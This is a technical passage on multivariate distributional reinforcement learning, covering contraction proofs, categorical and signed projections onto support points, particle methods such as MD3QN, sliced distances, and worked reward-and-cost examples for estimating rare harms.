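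The equation becomes Z(x) = r(x) + ΓZ(X′), where Γ is the diagonal matrix with entries γ_R and γ_C. In the earlier example, keeping γ_R = 0.9 and setting γ_C = 0.99 changes the bad outcome from (1, 18) to (1, 19.8). Its probability is still 0.1, and its reward and cost still come from the same successor.

Debes and Tuytelaars study a more general form, in which Γ can be any square matrix and can depend on the state and action. An off-diagonal entry adds part of one component of the future return to another. Their condition for contraction in Wasserstein distance uses the operator norm ‖Γ‖, the largest factor by which Γ can stretch any vector. The coupling proof changes only in that the difference between the updated points is now Γ(Z₁ − Z₂), whose length is at most ‖Γ‖ × ‖Z₁ − Z₂‖. The Bellman operator therefore contracts if the largest value of ‖Γ‖ over all states and actions is below 1.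 The norm of a diagonal matrix of discount factors is the largest of those factors, so discounting rewards by 0.9 and costs by 0.999 gives a contraction factor of 0.999.

MMD has no such guarantee. Debes and Tuytelaars compare a distribution on the points (0, 1000) and (0, −1000) with one on (1, 1000) and (1, −1000), each point with probability one half. Their update multiplies the points by a diagonal matrix with entries 0.75 and 0.00000075, whose norm is 0.75. The squared energy distance with α = 1 rises from 1.00 to 1.50. Before the update, the horizontal difference of 1 adds almost nothing to the distance between points that are 2,000 apart vertically. The update removes almost all of the vertical spread but keeps three quarters of the horizontal difference, so every point in one distribution is then about 0.75 from every point in the other.

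Those discount factors are extreme, but the same formula shows that the distance can also increase with ordinary ones. Suppose one estimate puts equal probability on the return vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other on (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Discounting with γ_R = 0.9 and γ_C = 0.99 increases the squared energy distance from 2.83 to 2.86.

Repeated exact updates still converge when the discount factors are unequal, because the Wasserstein distance keeps shrinking and the squared energy distance with α = 1 is never more than twice W₁. But an algorithm that approximates the distribution after every update usually relies on a guarantee that each update shrinks the distance, and this no longer holds for the energy distance. The same paper shows that distances averaged over projections can also grow, while taking the largest distance over all projections restores the guarantee.

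### When a solution exists, and how heavy its tails are

The contraction proof assumes finite moments, but a solution can exist without them. For scalar rewards and finitely many states and actions, Gerstenberg and colleagues find the exact condition. The equation has a solution if and only if

E[log⁺|R|] < ∞

at every essential state, where R is the reward there and log⁺ y is log y for y ≥ 1 and zero otherwise. A state is essential if the process can return to it from every state it leads to. Rewards at other states do not affect existence, because the process visits those states only finitely often.

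The condition is so weak that even rewards with a Cauchy distribution, which is too heavy-tailed to have a mean, satisfy it. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the sum could fail to converge only if rewards kept growing exponentially with t, and a finite expected logarithm rules that out. When the condition holds, the solution is unique among all distributions, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting estimate.

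This extends to vectors with a shared discount factor. After n updates, the estimate at x is the distribution of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿZₙ,

where Zₙ is a draw from the starting estimate at the state reached after n steps. The last term vanishes as n grows, and the rest converges if each of its components does. One can therefore check the condition for each signal separately, however the signals depend on one another.

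Gerstenberg and colleagues also connect return distributions to an older theory of random equations of the form X = AX + B, where A is a random matrix, B is a random vector, and the two sides have the same distribution. They stack the returns from all states into one vector X. B holds the rewards, and each row of A has a single non-zero entry, γ, in the column of the next state. The components of X are therefore returns from different states rather than from different reward signals. The theory covers general matrices, so it also applies to discount matrices.

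In that theory, a unique solution exists if A and B satisfy a similar logarithmic condition and products of independent copies of A shrink exponentially in the long run. This is weaker than requiring a norm below 1. For example, a problem with one state can have a constant discount matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). The matrix's norm is about 1.53, so it fails the Wasserstein criterion, and a single update can increase the distance. But both its eigenvalues are 0.9, so its powers shrink to zero and the equation has a unique solution.

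If every reward is at most K in size, every return is at most K/(1 − γ) in size. For example, with a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total never exceeds 100. If the rewards have finite p-th moments, the return does too.

Heavy tails carry over as well. Suppose the probability that a single cost exceeds x falls off like x⁻ᵃ for large x, where a is called the tail index. The total cost then has the same tail index. With one state and independent costs,

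P(Z_C > x) ≈ P(cost at one step > x) / (1 − γᵃ)

for large x. An extreme total almost always comes from one extreme cost, and the cost at step t still exceeds x after discounting with probability about γᵃᵗ × P(cost > x). Adding these up over all steps gives the formula. With a = 2 and γ = 0.99, the total is about 50 times as likely as a single cost to exceed a very high threshold. If a is below 1, the mean and the CVaR of the total cost are both infinite. With several states, the formula uses a weighted average of the tails at the states the process visits.

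Many simulated safety tasks have bounded costs, so this problem does not arise there. It matters more in finance and insurance, where losses can be heavy-tailed. An estimate that consists of finitely many points always has a largest cost, so it cannot reproduce such a tail.

### Why a program cannot run the exact recursion

The exact update converges, but the number of points it has to store can grow exponentially, as Wiltzer and colleagues point out. Suppose every state has two possible successors and the initial estimate at each state is a single point. If no two points coincide, the estimate at each state has two points after one update, four after two, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 after 20.

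With γ = 0.9, twenty updates guarantee only that the Wasserstein distance to the solution is at most 12% of its initial value. Guaranteeing a reduction to 1% takes 44 updates, which would produce 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, points per state. If the rewards have a continuous distribution, a single update produces infinitely many points.

This growth is the same for one signal as for several. An algorithm has to replace the updated distribution with a simpler one after every step, and the contraction proof carries over directly only if that replacement never increases the distance between two estimates.

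## Storing the joint distribution on a fixed set of points

With one reward, it is simple to replace a value that an update has moved off the fixed list of a categorical representation. The program splits the value's probability between the two nearest listed values. If the listed costs are 0, 10 and 20, a cost of 18 becomes 20 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, which keeps the mean at 18. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) summarises the known result that, in this scalar case, alternating the Bellman update with this projection converges to a fixed point, and that adding more values to the list brings the fixed point as close to the true distribution as desired.

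In two or more dimensions, it is less obvious how to split a point's probability among its neighbours. *Foundations* (Wiltzer et al., 2024) uses the split that minimises the MMD. An earlier multivariate categorical method by Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023) worked only on uniform grids, and its projection had no theoretical justification.

### The method step by step

The basic version assumes that the program knows the transition probabilities and the reward vectors.

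1. **Choose support points.** Each state x gets a finite set of points ξ₁, …, ξ_N in d-dimensional space. The points can differ between states and need not form a grid. The estimate at x is a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_N.
2. **Apply the Bellman update.** Every support point ξ of every successor x′ moves to r(x) + γξ. Its new weight is its old probability times P(x′ | x).
3. **Project.** Find the probabilities on the support points of x that minimise the MMD to the updated distribution.
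4. **Repeat** for all states until the estimates stop changing.

If a state has 2,601 support points and three successors, step 2 produces 7,803 moved points and step 3 reduces them to 2,601 probabilities again. Storage therefore stays constant however many updates the program runs.

Step 3 is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Written out for a list of probabilities p, the squared MMD is

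MMD² = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ κ(ξᵢ, ξⱼ) − 2 Σⱼ pⱼ qⱼ + constant,

where κ is the kernel and qⱼ is the average similarity between ξⱼ and a draw from the updated distribution. The program minimises this subject to pⱼ ≥ 0 for every j and Σⱼ pⱼ = 1. The objective is convex, so an ordinary solver finds the minimum.

All the experiments use the energy distance with α = 1, written as the kernel κ(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖). This kernel gives half the squared MMD that −‖x − y‖ does, but leads to the same probabilities. With it, the MMD between two single points a distance D apart is √D.

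For example, suppose the fixed points are the 16 pairs (reward, cost) with whole-number values from 0 to 3, and the updated distribution puts all its probability on (2.5, 0). The probabilities that minimize the MMD are 0.4685 each on (2, 0) and (3, 0), and 0.0315 each on (2, 1) and (3, 1). An even split between (2, 0) and (3, 0) would keep the cost at zero, but its MMD is slightly higher, at 0.500 instead of 0.497.

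The projection has thus given a harmless outcome a 6.3% chance of a cost of 1. A finer grid moves the misplaced probability closer to zero cost but does not remove it. This representation is therefore unreliable for estimating the probability of any cost at all. It is safer to estimate the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold several grid steps above zero.

### Why the repeated update converges

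The Bellman operator shrinks the MMD by the factor γ^(α/2), so convergence follows if the projection never increases the MMD. The MMD is the distance between distributions in a function space. In that space, the distributions on a fixed set of support points form a convex set, because any mixture of two of them is also a distribution on those points. Moving two points to their nearest points in a closed convex set never increases the distance between them, so projecting two distributions to the nearest ones on the support points never increases their MMD.

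Updating and then projecting therefore also shrinks the MMD by a factor of γ^(α/2). By Banach's theorem, this combined step has exactly one fixed point, and the estimates converge to it geometrically from any start. This argument applies only when all signals share one discount factor, because the energy distance can grow during an update if reward and cost have separate factors.

The fixed point is the distribution that the update and projection together leave unchanged. It is not the true joint return distribution, which usually has mass off the support points. The distance between the two depends on how densely the points cover the space.

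### Why sampled learning is harder

A learner without a model bootstraps from observed transitions, and it projects each target onto the support points of the current state before moving its estimate towards it. A single target reflects only one successor. The standard proof of convergence needs the targets to be right on average, meaning that the average of the projected targets equals the projection of the averaged target. This holds if the projection Π is affine:

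Π(λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂) = λΠ(μ₁) + (1 − λ)Π(μ₂)

for all distributions μ₁ and μ₂ and all λ between 0 and 1.

With one reward, the projection is affine because it splits the probability at each value between the neighbouring points, regardless of where the rest of the probability lies. The noise in each sampled target therefore averages to exactly zero over the possible next steps. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) use this property in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* to prove that the estimates converge with probability one.

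With two or more rewards, affinity fails. Wiltzer and colleagues give a counterexample on the same 16 points. Let μ₁ be a single point at (1.5, 1.5), let μ₂ be a single point at (2.5, 0), and let λ = 0.8. One can project each point and then mix the results, or mix first and then project:

| Support point | Project, then mix | Mix, then project |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1999 | 0.2057 |
| (1, 2) | 0.1999 | 0.1959 |
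| (2, 0) | 0.0937 | 0.0796 |
| (2, 1) | 0.2062 | 0.2413 |
| (2, 2) | 0.1999 | 0.2026 |
| (3, 0) | 0.0937 | 0.0787 |
| (3, 1) | 0.0063 | 0 |

The other nine points have probability zero in both columns. The paper prints the two column headings the other way round, but a hand calculation gives the order above. The projection of (1.5, 1.5) puts 0.25 on each of the four surrounding points, which adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to each. The projection of (2.5, 0) adds 0.2 × 0.4685 = 0.0937 to (2, 0) and (3, 0), and 0.2 × 0.0315 = 0.0063 to (2, 1) and (3, 1). These sums match the first column. The second column adds up to 1.004, presumably because of the solver's tolerance, but an exact solution also gives 0.242 at (2, 1), so the tolerance does not explain the difference between the columns.

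Suppose these two points are the targets from two possible successors, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A learner that averages projected samples moves toward the first column, while the exact projected update gives the second. If the second coordinate is a cost, the true probability of a cost of at least 1 is 0.8, compared with about 0.81 in the first column and about 0.84 in the second.

The projection is non-affine because probabilities can't be negative, and which points this constraint affects depends on the whole distribution being projected. For the point (1.5, 1.5), slightly negative weights on the outer points would lower the MMD further, so the constraint holds those weights at zero. In one dimension with α = 1, the best weights are never negative even without the constraint, so the projection is affine.

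The counterexample invalidates the standard proof, but sampled learning with ordinary probabilities may still converge. The update that averages the projected targets over the successors is a contraction in MMD, because each projection is non-expansive and averaging cannot increase the largest distance. It therefore has a single fixed point, which generally differs from that of the exact projected update.

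### Allowing negative weights

Wiltzer and colleagues repair the proof by dropping the constraint pⱼ ≥ 0 and keeping only Σⱼ pⱼ = 1, so the weights form a signed measure with total mass 1. Minimising a quadratic function under this one linear constraint means solving a system of linear equations, whose solution is an affine function of the target. The projection is still non-expansive, because these signed measures form a flat, and therefore convex, set.

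The Bellman update needs no change, since one can shift and shrink points with negative weights like any others. After a step from x to x′ with reward vector r, the learner makes the update

η(x) ← (1 − a) η(x) + a × Π[distribution of r + γZ′, with Z′ from η(x′)],

where a is the step size and Π is now the signed projection. "Distribution" here includes signed measures. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability one to the unique fixed point of the signed projected update. The theorem covers a fixed policy and a table with separate weights for each state. As usual for such results, the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate and the learner must keep updating every state. The experiments use a step size of k^(−3/5) at step k. Constant step sizes gave similar results but were less stable.

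Signed weights can also be useful with a single reward. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses them because a linear function of state features can produce negative outputs, regardless of the projection.

The convergence theorem does not tell a user how much data the method needs. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, give the first such rates for the signed method. With independently sampled transitions, the number needed for an MMD error of ε grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

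1 / [ρ_min (1 − γ)^(1+α) ε²],

where ρ_min is the share of samples that come from the least-sampled state. For α = 1 this is the same rate as with one reward. Kaya and Hashemi also prove that no estimator can improve on the leading term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. A state that supplies one sample in 10,000 therefore requires about a hundred times as much data as one that supplies one in 100.

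The number of support points does not appear in this formula. It determines how much computation each update requires, but it has almost no effect on how many transitions the learner needs. With many signals, the main difficulty is therefore computation and memory.

### Reading a harm probability from signed weights

A negative weight is not a probability and has no meaning as a frequency. It is a correction that lets the weights as a whole match the target more closely in MMD. The point (1.5, 1.5) shows how this can mislead someone who adds up weights to find a probability. Its signed projection onto the 16 points has approximately these weights:

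- 0.282 on each of the four surrounding points,
- −0.010 on each of the eight other points along the edges,
- −0.012 on each of the four corners.

The weights add up to 1. If the second coordinate is cost, the true cost is 1.5 with certainty, but the weights give the highest cost, 3, a "probability" of −4.4%, and give costs of 1 and 2 a combined "probability" of 108.8%.

Quantiles also become ambiguous, because the running total of the weights can fall as the cost rises. Using these weights in the formula for CVaR can therefore produce a meaningless number. For rare harms, a signed total of 0.001 could be the difference between larger positive and negative errors.

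Wiltzer and colleagues therefore project the final estimate onto true probability distributions, using the quadratic program with the constraint pⱼ ≥ 0 restored. In the example, this puts 0.25 on each of the four surrounding points, the same result as using the constraint from the start. This step should come only after learning, because projecting onto probabilities during learning would make the update non-affine again. Setting the negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest is a different operation, which the error bound does not cover.

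The second projection removes impossible probabilities but not the rounding to the grid. The projected distribution gives a 50% chance that the cost is at least 2, though the true chance is zero. Even when the MMD is small, the estimated probability of an event can be inaccurate if a lot of mass lies near the event's threshold.

### How many points are enough

For m evenly spaced support points and signals between 0 and R_max, Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the fixed point of the method with ordinary probabilities satisfies

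MMD to the truth ≤ d^(α/4) R_max^(α/2) / [(1 − γ^(α/2)) (1 − γ)^(α/2) (m^(1/d) − 2)^(α/2)].

The error bound depends on the number of points m only through m^(1/d), the number of points along each axis. The proof bounds the error of one projection by the size of the largest grid cell, and the factor 1/(1 − γ^(α/2)) accounts for the errors of repeated projections. The signed fixed point satisfies the same kind of bound. Projecting it back onto probabilities adds the error of one more projection, which raises the bound by 0.5% for α = 1 and γ = 0.99.

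Keeping C51's 51 points on every axis has the following consequences, where the last column is the number of points that would halve the bound at α = 1:

| Number of signals d | Points at 51 per axis | Kernel values κ(ξᵢ, ξⱼ) | Points to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2,601 | 198 |
| 2 | 2,601 | 6.8 million | 39,204 |
| 3 | 132,651 | 17.6 billion | 7,762,392 |

Storing all the kernel values for d = 3 at 8 bytes each would take about 141 gigabytes. With the number of points fixed at 2,601, the bound is about 9 times as large for two signals as for one, and about 20 times as large for three.

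The bound is useful for judging how fast errors shrink, but it is too loose to limit the error when γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and each axis has 51 points. For two signals, the bound is 10.5, while the MMD between any two distributions on the possible return vectors is at most 3.8. The bound is also too loose for a single reward, where it is 8.8 and the largest possible MMD is 3.2, even though C51 works well in practice.

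Kaya and Hashemi use a sharper condition. Let h be the largest distance from any possible return vector to its nearest support point. For α = 1, the total error is at most ε if h ≤ ε²(1 − γ)/4. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (the MMD between two single points a distance of 1 apart), a uniform grid that satisfies this condition has 80,656 points for two signals and about 42 million for three. The condition may not be necessary, so smaller grids may do well.

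A full grid is practical for one reward and one cost. Each state needs a few thousand weights, and all states can share one table of kernel values if they use the same support points. With signed weights, a program can also factorise the linear system once and reuse the factorisation for every update. For ten signals, a full grid is impractical because even five points per axis make 9.8 million points.

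An irregular support can need fewer points, because only return vectors that the policy produces need a support point nearby, and these may fill a small part of the space. If cost is nearly always zero, most of the points can sit at low cost, with a few covering the severe cases. But the user has to choose the points before learning, when they may not know where the severe cases lie. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the error of a particle-based form of dynamic programming grows only polynomially with d, so they expect movable particles to suit high dimensions better.

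### Simulations

The first simulation in the *Foundations* paper uses dynamic programming with known transition probabilities on three-state problems. The reward vector in each state is 1 − γ in that state's component and zero in the other two. The return vector then consists of the discounted shares of time that a trajectory spends in each state, and its distribution is the distributional successor measure. The three shares add up to one, so every return vector lies in a triangle even though d = 3. Wiltzer and colleagues report that the method accurately approximated this distribution and the return distributions for two held-out reward functions. They show the comparison in plots and give no numerical error.

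In the second simulation, Wiltzer and colleagues tested learning from sampled transitions on 100 random decision processes, each with two random signals. They then predicted the return distributions for new reward functions, each a weighted sum of the two signals, and measured the error by Cramér distance. This distance compares the cumulative distributions of a single variable and matches the MMD with α = 1 and d = 1. They compared a tabular version of Zhang and colleagues' particle method to categorical learning with and without negative weights. Each method used between 100 and 500 points.

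The error of both categorical methods fell sharply as the number of points increased. The particle method did well with few points but improved little with more. Wiltzer and colleagues suspect that it got stuck in local minima, because the MMD is not convex in the particles' positions. A plot with 400 points supports this explanation. It shows particles bunched together in some areas and others left where the true distribution has little mass. The version with ordinary probabilities also improved with more points, which suggests that the failure of affinity matters more for the proof than for accuracy on these problems.

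With three signals, the same experiment used up to 1,000 points. A regular grid of that size has only ten points per axis, so the categorical method used random support points. The experiment tested only the signed version of this method, which could still outperform the particle method but needed many more points to do so than with two signals.

Both experiments evaluate predictions for weighted sums of the signals. Accurate distributions for enough weighted sums would determine the joint distribution, but the average error over random reward functions is weak evidence of how accurately a method estimates the probability of a specific event, such as a high reward together with serious harm. The random decision processes also were not designed to include a rare catastrophe.

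The final example uses a neural network instead of a table. The environment shows images of a car in a parking lot with an obstacle between the car and its parking spot. The first signal is the car's horizontal position, and the second is 1 when the car is parked and 0 otherwise. In the training trajectories, the car passes the obstacle symmetrically on the left or right, so the mean of the first return is zero. A policy that drove straight through the obstacle would have the same mean, but its first return would be concentrated near zero. The observed policy never produces a first return near zero.

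A convolutional network, the usual type for images, outputs signed weights for a fixed set of points. The program applies the projection only to the learning targets, so training doesn't have to differentiate through it. Both this signed categorical network and a particle network learned that the car never takes the middle route, though some particles lay in regions of low probability.

Wiltzer and colleagues also compared the two networks on two new reward functions. For the one that rewards passing the obstacle on the left with a wide margin, the Cramér error was 0.0806 for the categorical network and 0.0823 for the particle network. For the one that rewards parking quickly, the errors were 0.0091 and 0.0088, respectively. These differences of 2% and 3% come from a single environment, so they give no reason to prefer either network. The convergence theorem does not extend to these networks,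 because changing a network's parameters for one image also changes its estimates for others.

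## Learning the joint distribution with movable particles

A particle representation stores the joint distribution as M movable vectors, each with weight 1/M. The user does not have to guess where the severe costs will lie, and storage grows only in proportion to the number of signals. With ten signals, 500 particles take 5,000 numbers per state. But the learner has to work out where each particle should go, which is harder for vectors than for single numbers.

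### Why quantiles do not carry over

For one reward, quantile methods solve this problem by giving each particle a level τ between 0 and 1. The particle moves up by τ times the step size when a target is above it, and down by 1 − τ times the step size when a target is below it. These moves balance when a fraction τ of the targets fall below the particle, which puts it at the τ-quantile. With ten particles, the usual levels are 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, so each particle has its own place in the order.

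This rule depends on whether one value is above or below another, but vectors have no natural order. For example, a harmful success, (10, 20), is neither above nor below a harmless failure, (0, 0). Applying the rule to each component separately gives only the marginal distributions.

*Knothe-Rosenblatt Quantile Regression for Risk-sensitive Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Kim and Woo, 2026) restores an order by taking the components one at a time. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map draws a uniform random level for each component. It converts the first level into a value of the first component with that component's ordinary quantile function, and the second level into a value of the second component with its quantile function given the first value. Each later component is converted the same way, given all the values before it.

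Take policy B from the earlier example, which has an 80% chance of a harmless success, 10% of a harmful success and 10% of a harmless failure. With the reward first, the map works like this:

- The reward is 0 for levels up to 0.1 and 10 for higher levels.
- If the reward is 0, the cost is 0 at every level.
- If the reward is 10, the cost is 0 for levels up to 8/9 and 20 for higher levels.

Drawing the levels at random reproduces the three probabilities exactly. Putting the cost first changes the map but gives the same joint distribution. The cost is then 0 up to level 0.9 and 20 above it. When the cost is 20, the reward is always 10. When the cost is 0, the reward is 0 up to level 1/9 and 10 above it.

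The same pair of levels can give different outcomes under the two orders. At level 0.05 for reward and 0.95 for cost, the reward-first map gives (0, 0), a harmless failure, while the cost-first map gives (10, 20), a harmful success. Event probabilities and CVaRs computed from random draws don't depend on the order, but a risk measure that uses the outcome at particular levels does.

*Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) uses the map because it is easy to model with step functions, even though it depends on the ordering and doesn't minimize transport distance. *Distribution learning via neural differential equations* (2025) gives the recursive construction for continuous densities that stay above a positive constant. Returns with a few discrete outcomes violate that condition, but sampling through conditional quantiles still works for them, as the example shows.

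The method of Yoo and colleagues extends IQN, a scalar algorithm whose network takes a level as input and outputs the matching quantile. They want a true quantile map because they define risk for whole vectors, and they criticise MMD-based methods for not guaranteeing one. To reduce the effect of the arbitrary order, they use a transformer without positional encoding, the extra input that normally marks each item's place in a list. But the disagreement in the example is a property of the exact map, so no network can remove it once the order is fixed. They also guarantee that their critics converge under the distributional Bellman operator.

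### One particle update

Most multivariate methods do without an order. They treat the particles as an unlabelled cloud and compare the whole cloud with a cloud of targets. After a step from x to x′ with reward vector r, one update runs as follows:

1. The network predicts M vectors z₁, …, z_M for the state x.
2. The network, or a slowly changing copy of it, predicts M vectors z′₁, …, z′_M for x′.
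3. The learner forms the targets r + γz′ⱼ.
4. It computes a distance between predictions and targets, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it.

Suppose M = 2, γ = 0.9 and r = (1, 0), and the loss is the squared energy distance with α = 1. The predictions at x are (8, 2) and (6, 10), and those at x′ are (10, 0) and (0, 20), so the targets are (10, 0) and (1, 18). The average distance between a prediction and a target is 10.12. The average distance between two draws from the predictions is 4.12, and between two draws from the targets it is 10.06. The loss is therefore 2 × 10.12 − 4.12 − 10.06 = 6.06.

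A gradient step on this loss pulls each particle towards every target with equal strength, regardless of distance, and pushes the particles away from each other. Without this repulsion, the two particles could end up in the same place. With a step size of 1, the particle at (8, 2) moves to (8.27, 1.62), towards the harmless target, and the particle at (6, 10) moves to (5.80, 10.44), towards the harmful one. This lowers the loss to 5.60.

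In a network the particles don't move freely, because a change to the parameters also moves the particles of other states. Practical MMD methods usually average over all pairs, including each particle paired with itself, as in this calculation. Debes and Tuytelaars report that this version has lower variance and trains more stably than the version without self-pairs.

### MD3QN and its baseline

Zhang and colleagues extended this update to joint return distributions in 2021 with MD3QN, which builds on a scalar method called MMDQN. Because MD3QN is a control algorithm, it must also choose an action at x′ in step 2. It picks the action whose particles have the highest mean total reward across all sources, and uses that action's particles to form every component of the targets.

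In mazes that the agent sees as images, with several strongly correlated rewards, MD3QN learned particles that accurately matched the true joint distribution. These mazes became a standard test. MD3QN also beat HRA, the hybrid reward architecture, on Atari games whose scores split into separate sources.

HRA learns only means, and it also differs from MD3QN in how it bootstraps. For each source, it uses the next action that is best for that source alone. Suppose one action at the next state leads to returns of (10, 0) and another to (0, 10). HRA predicts (10, 10), a total of 20, though neither action earns more than 10. MD3QN uses one action for all sources and predicts a total of 10. The comparison therefore also includes the effect of using a common action. RD², another earlier method, would be a fairer baseline because it keeps separate mean values but chooses one action for all sources.

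### Choosing a distance

The methods differ mainly in the loss they use instead of the Wasserstein distance, which is the obvious choice but takes a lot of computation for two sets of points.

The Bellman GAN of Freirich and colleagues trains a second network to estimate the Wasserstein distance. It relies on a dual formula:

W₁(μ, ν) = max over f of E f(X) − E f(Y),

where X has distribution μ, Y has distribution ν, and the score function f may not change by more than 1 per unit of distance. In the earlier comparison between a true joint distribution and the product of its marginals, W₁ was 1.62. A function that attains this gives a score of 0 to the two outcomes that really occur, (10, 0) and (1, 18), and a score of −9 to the two that never do. The second network, the discriminator, searches for such a function, while the first learns to generate return vectors that score well. Debes and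 Tuytelaars point out that trained discriminators often violate the limit on f and stop short of the maximum, so the loss can differ a lot from the true distance. The contraction proof assumes the exact distance.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Regularized Wasserstein Loss* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a Sinkhorn divergence, which adds a penalty favouring spread-out plans to the transport problem so that a fast iteration can solve it. The divergence approaches the Wasserstein distance as the penalty weakens and an MMD as it strengthens.

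Debes and Tuytelaars use slicing, which projects both clouds onto L random directions and averages the resulting one-dimensional distances. The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance is easy to compute by sorting both sets of numbers and comparing the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. They also use the Cramér distance and a one-dimensional MMD. A max-sliced version searches for the direction in which the clouds differ most.

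For n particles and a shared discount factor γ, the options compare as follows:

| Loss | Cost of one comparison | Contraction of the exact update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial W₁ (Bellman GAN) | training a second network | factor γ for exact W₁ | discriminator only approximates W₁ |
| MMD (MD3QN) | n² | factor √γ for the energy distance (α = 1), no proof for Gaussian mixtures | choice of kernel |
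| Sinkhorn | n² per iteration | proved | biased gradients from one successor |
| Sliced Wasserstein | L n log n | factor γ | biased gradients from one successor |
| Sliced Cramér | L n log n | factor √γ | can grow under unequal discounts |
| Max-sliced Wasserstein | n log n per direction tried | factor γ, also holds for discount matrices | biased gradients from one successor |

With n = 500 particles and L = 50 directions, slicing takes L n log₂ n, or about 224,000, operations, ignoring constants. An exact Wasserstein solver takes n³ log₂ n, or about 1.1 billion, which is n²/L = 5,000 times as many. MMD takes n² = 250,000, only slightly more than slicing. With 128 particles, a common choice, MMD takes about 16,000 operations and slicing about 45,000. Slicing has a large advantage over MMD only with thousands of particles.

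The Cramér entry is also based on the formula that needs the least computation. For training, Debes and Tuytelaars describe an estimator that compares every target with every particle along each direction. At these sizes, it makes 12.5 million comparisons, the same number as sliced MMD.

The distances also differ in how well a finite sample represents a distribution. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance in d > 2 dimensions, the error from using n samples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) in the worst case, so halving it with ten signals takes about a thousand times as many samples. The sliced distances have the same rate as in one dimension, regardless of d. The error bound for the max-sliced distance includes a power of d log n / n, which is still mild.

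The dimension-free rate is less useful than it sounds, because the sliced distance itself shrinks as d grows. For two single points a distance D apart, the sliced W₂ distance is D/√d, since a random direction captures only a small part of the difference. With ten signals, two points a distance 1 apart have a sliced distance of about 0.32. The loss needs few samples, but it is less sensitive to differences in each component.

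Practitioners have preferred Gaussian mixture kernels for MMD, like MD3QN's, even though they lack a contraction proof. A recent comparison gives little reason for this preference. Haußmann and Kandemir trained the same control algorithm with an MD3QN critic and with an energy-distance critic on four simulated robot tasks, with five to ten runs each. The energy-distance critic had a higher average return on three of the four tasks, including the ant (2,928 against 1,233) and the half-cheetah (10,098 against 8,986), and was about level on the walker. Its learned distributions were closer to the observed returns on the ant and the half-cheetah, but further away on the walker and the hopper. Several of the intervals overlap, so the energy distance was not clearly better, but it was at least competitive, and its kernel has a contraction proof.

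### Slicing with unequal discount factors

Slicing preserves contraction under a shared γ for a simple reason. Projecting onto a direction θ turns the vector update into a scalar one:

θ·(r + γZ′) = θ·r + γ(θ·Z′).

The projected distribution along each direction therefore goes through an ordinary one-dimensional Bellman update, with the usual contraction factor. Averaging over directions does not change that factor.

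With a discount matrix Γ, the same step gives θ·ΓZ′ = (Γᵀθ)·Z′. The update now projects the old distributions onto the direction of Γᵀθ instead of θ, and scales the result by the length of Γᵀθ. If Γ turns most directions towards the one in which two distributions differ most, their average difference over all directions can increase.

Debes and Tuytelaars construct such a case. One distribution puts probability one half on each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other on each of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The discount factors are 0.9 for the first component and 0.009 for the second. The sliced W₁ distance rises from 0.527 to 0.567, even though every vector gets shorter by at least a tenth. Before the update, the two distributions have similar projections onto many of the diagonal directions. Afterwards, the second distribution has almost collapsed to the origin, while the first is still spread out along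 nearly every direction. The sliced Cramér distance rises by the same 7.6%, and sliced MMDs with several kernels also rise.

These discount factors are extreme. With 0.99 and 0.9, the sliced W₁ distance between the same two distributions falls from 0.527 to 0.500. This doesn't guarantee a decrease for other distributions, but it suggests that mild differences between discount factors are less of a problem for slicing than the counterexample might imply.

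Taking the maximum over directions repairs the proof. Rescaled to unit length, Γᵀθ is one of the directions the maximum already covers, and its original length is at most ‖Γ‖. So the largest projected distance after the update is at most the contraction factor for ‖Γ‖ times the largest one before. In the example, the max-sliced W₁ distance falls from 1 to 0.9. But a program can't compute the maximum exactly. It improves a direction by gradient ascent, which may stop at a direction that doesn't give the largest distance.

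### Learning from one observed successor

The exact update mixes the distributions of all possible successors, but a learner usually sees only one successor at a time. If it reduces the distance to that successor's targets at each step, it minimises the average of these distances over many steps, which is not the same as minimising the distance to the mixture. Debes and Tuytelaars therefore ask whether the gradient from a sampled target equals, on average, the gradient for the whole target distribution, which they call the unbiased sample gradient property.

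The earlier update example shows what goes wrong without it. From state x, the target is (10, 0) with probability 0.9 and (1, 18) with probability 0.1, depending on the successor. Suppose the learner has ten particles at x and sees these targets one at a time:

| Loss | Where the ten particles settle | 10% CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | all at (10, 0) | 0 |
| squared W₂ | all at (9.1, 1.8) | 1.8 |
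| squared energy distance | nine at (10, 0), one at (1, 18) | 18 |

The true CVaR is 18. When the target is a single point, the only transport plan is to move every particle there, so the Wasserstein loss is the average distance from the particles to that point. Each particle therefore minimises its own average loss independently of the others. The best position is the more common outcome for W₁ and the mean for squared W₂, so no particle represents the rare harm, however many particles there are.

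The squared energy distance avoids this because of the repulsion between particles. The target distribution appears only in the average distance to the particles, which is linear in that distribution, and in a term that doesn't affect the gradient. Averaging over sampled successors therefore gives the right gradient. The same argument applies to every squared MMD, including the squared Cramér distance.

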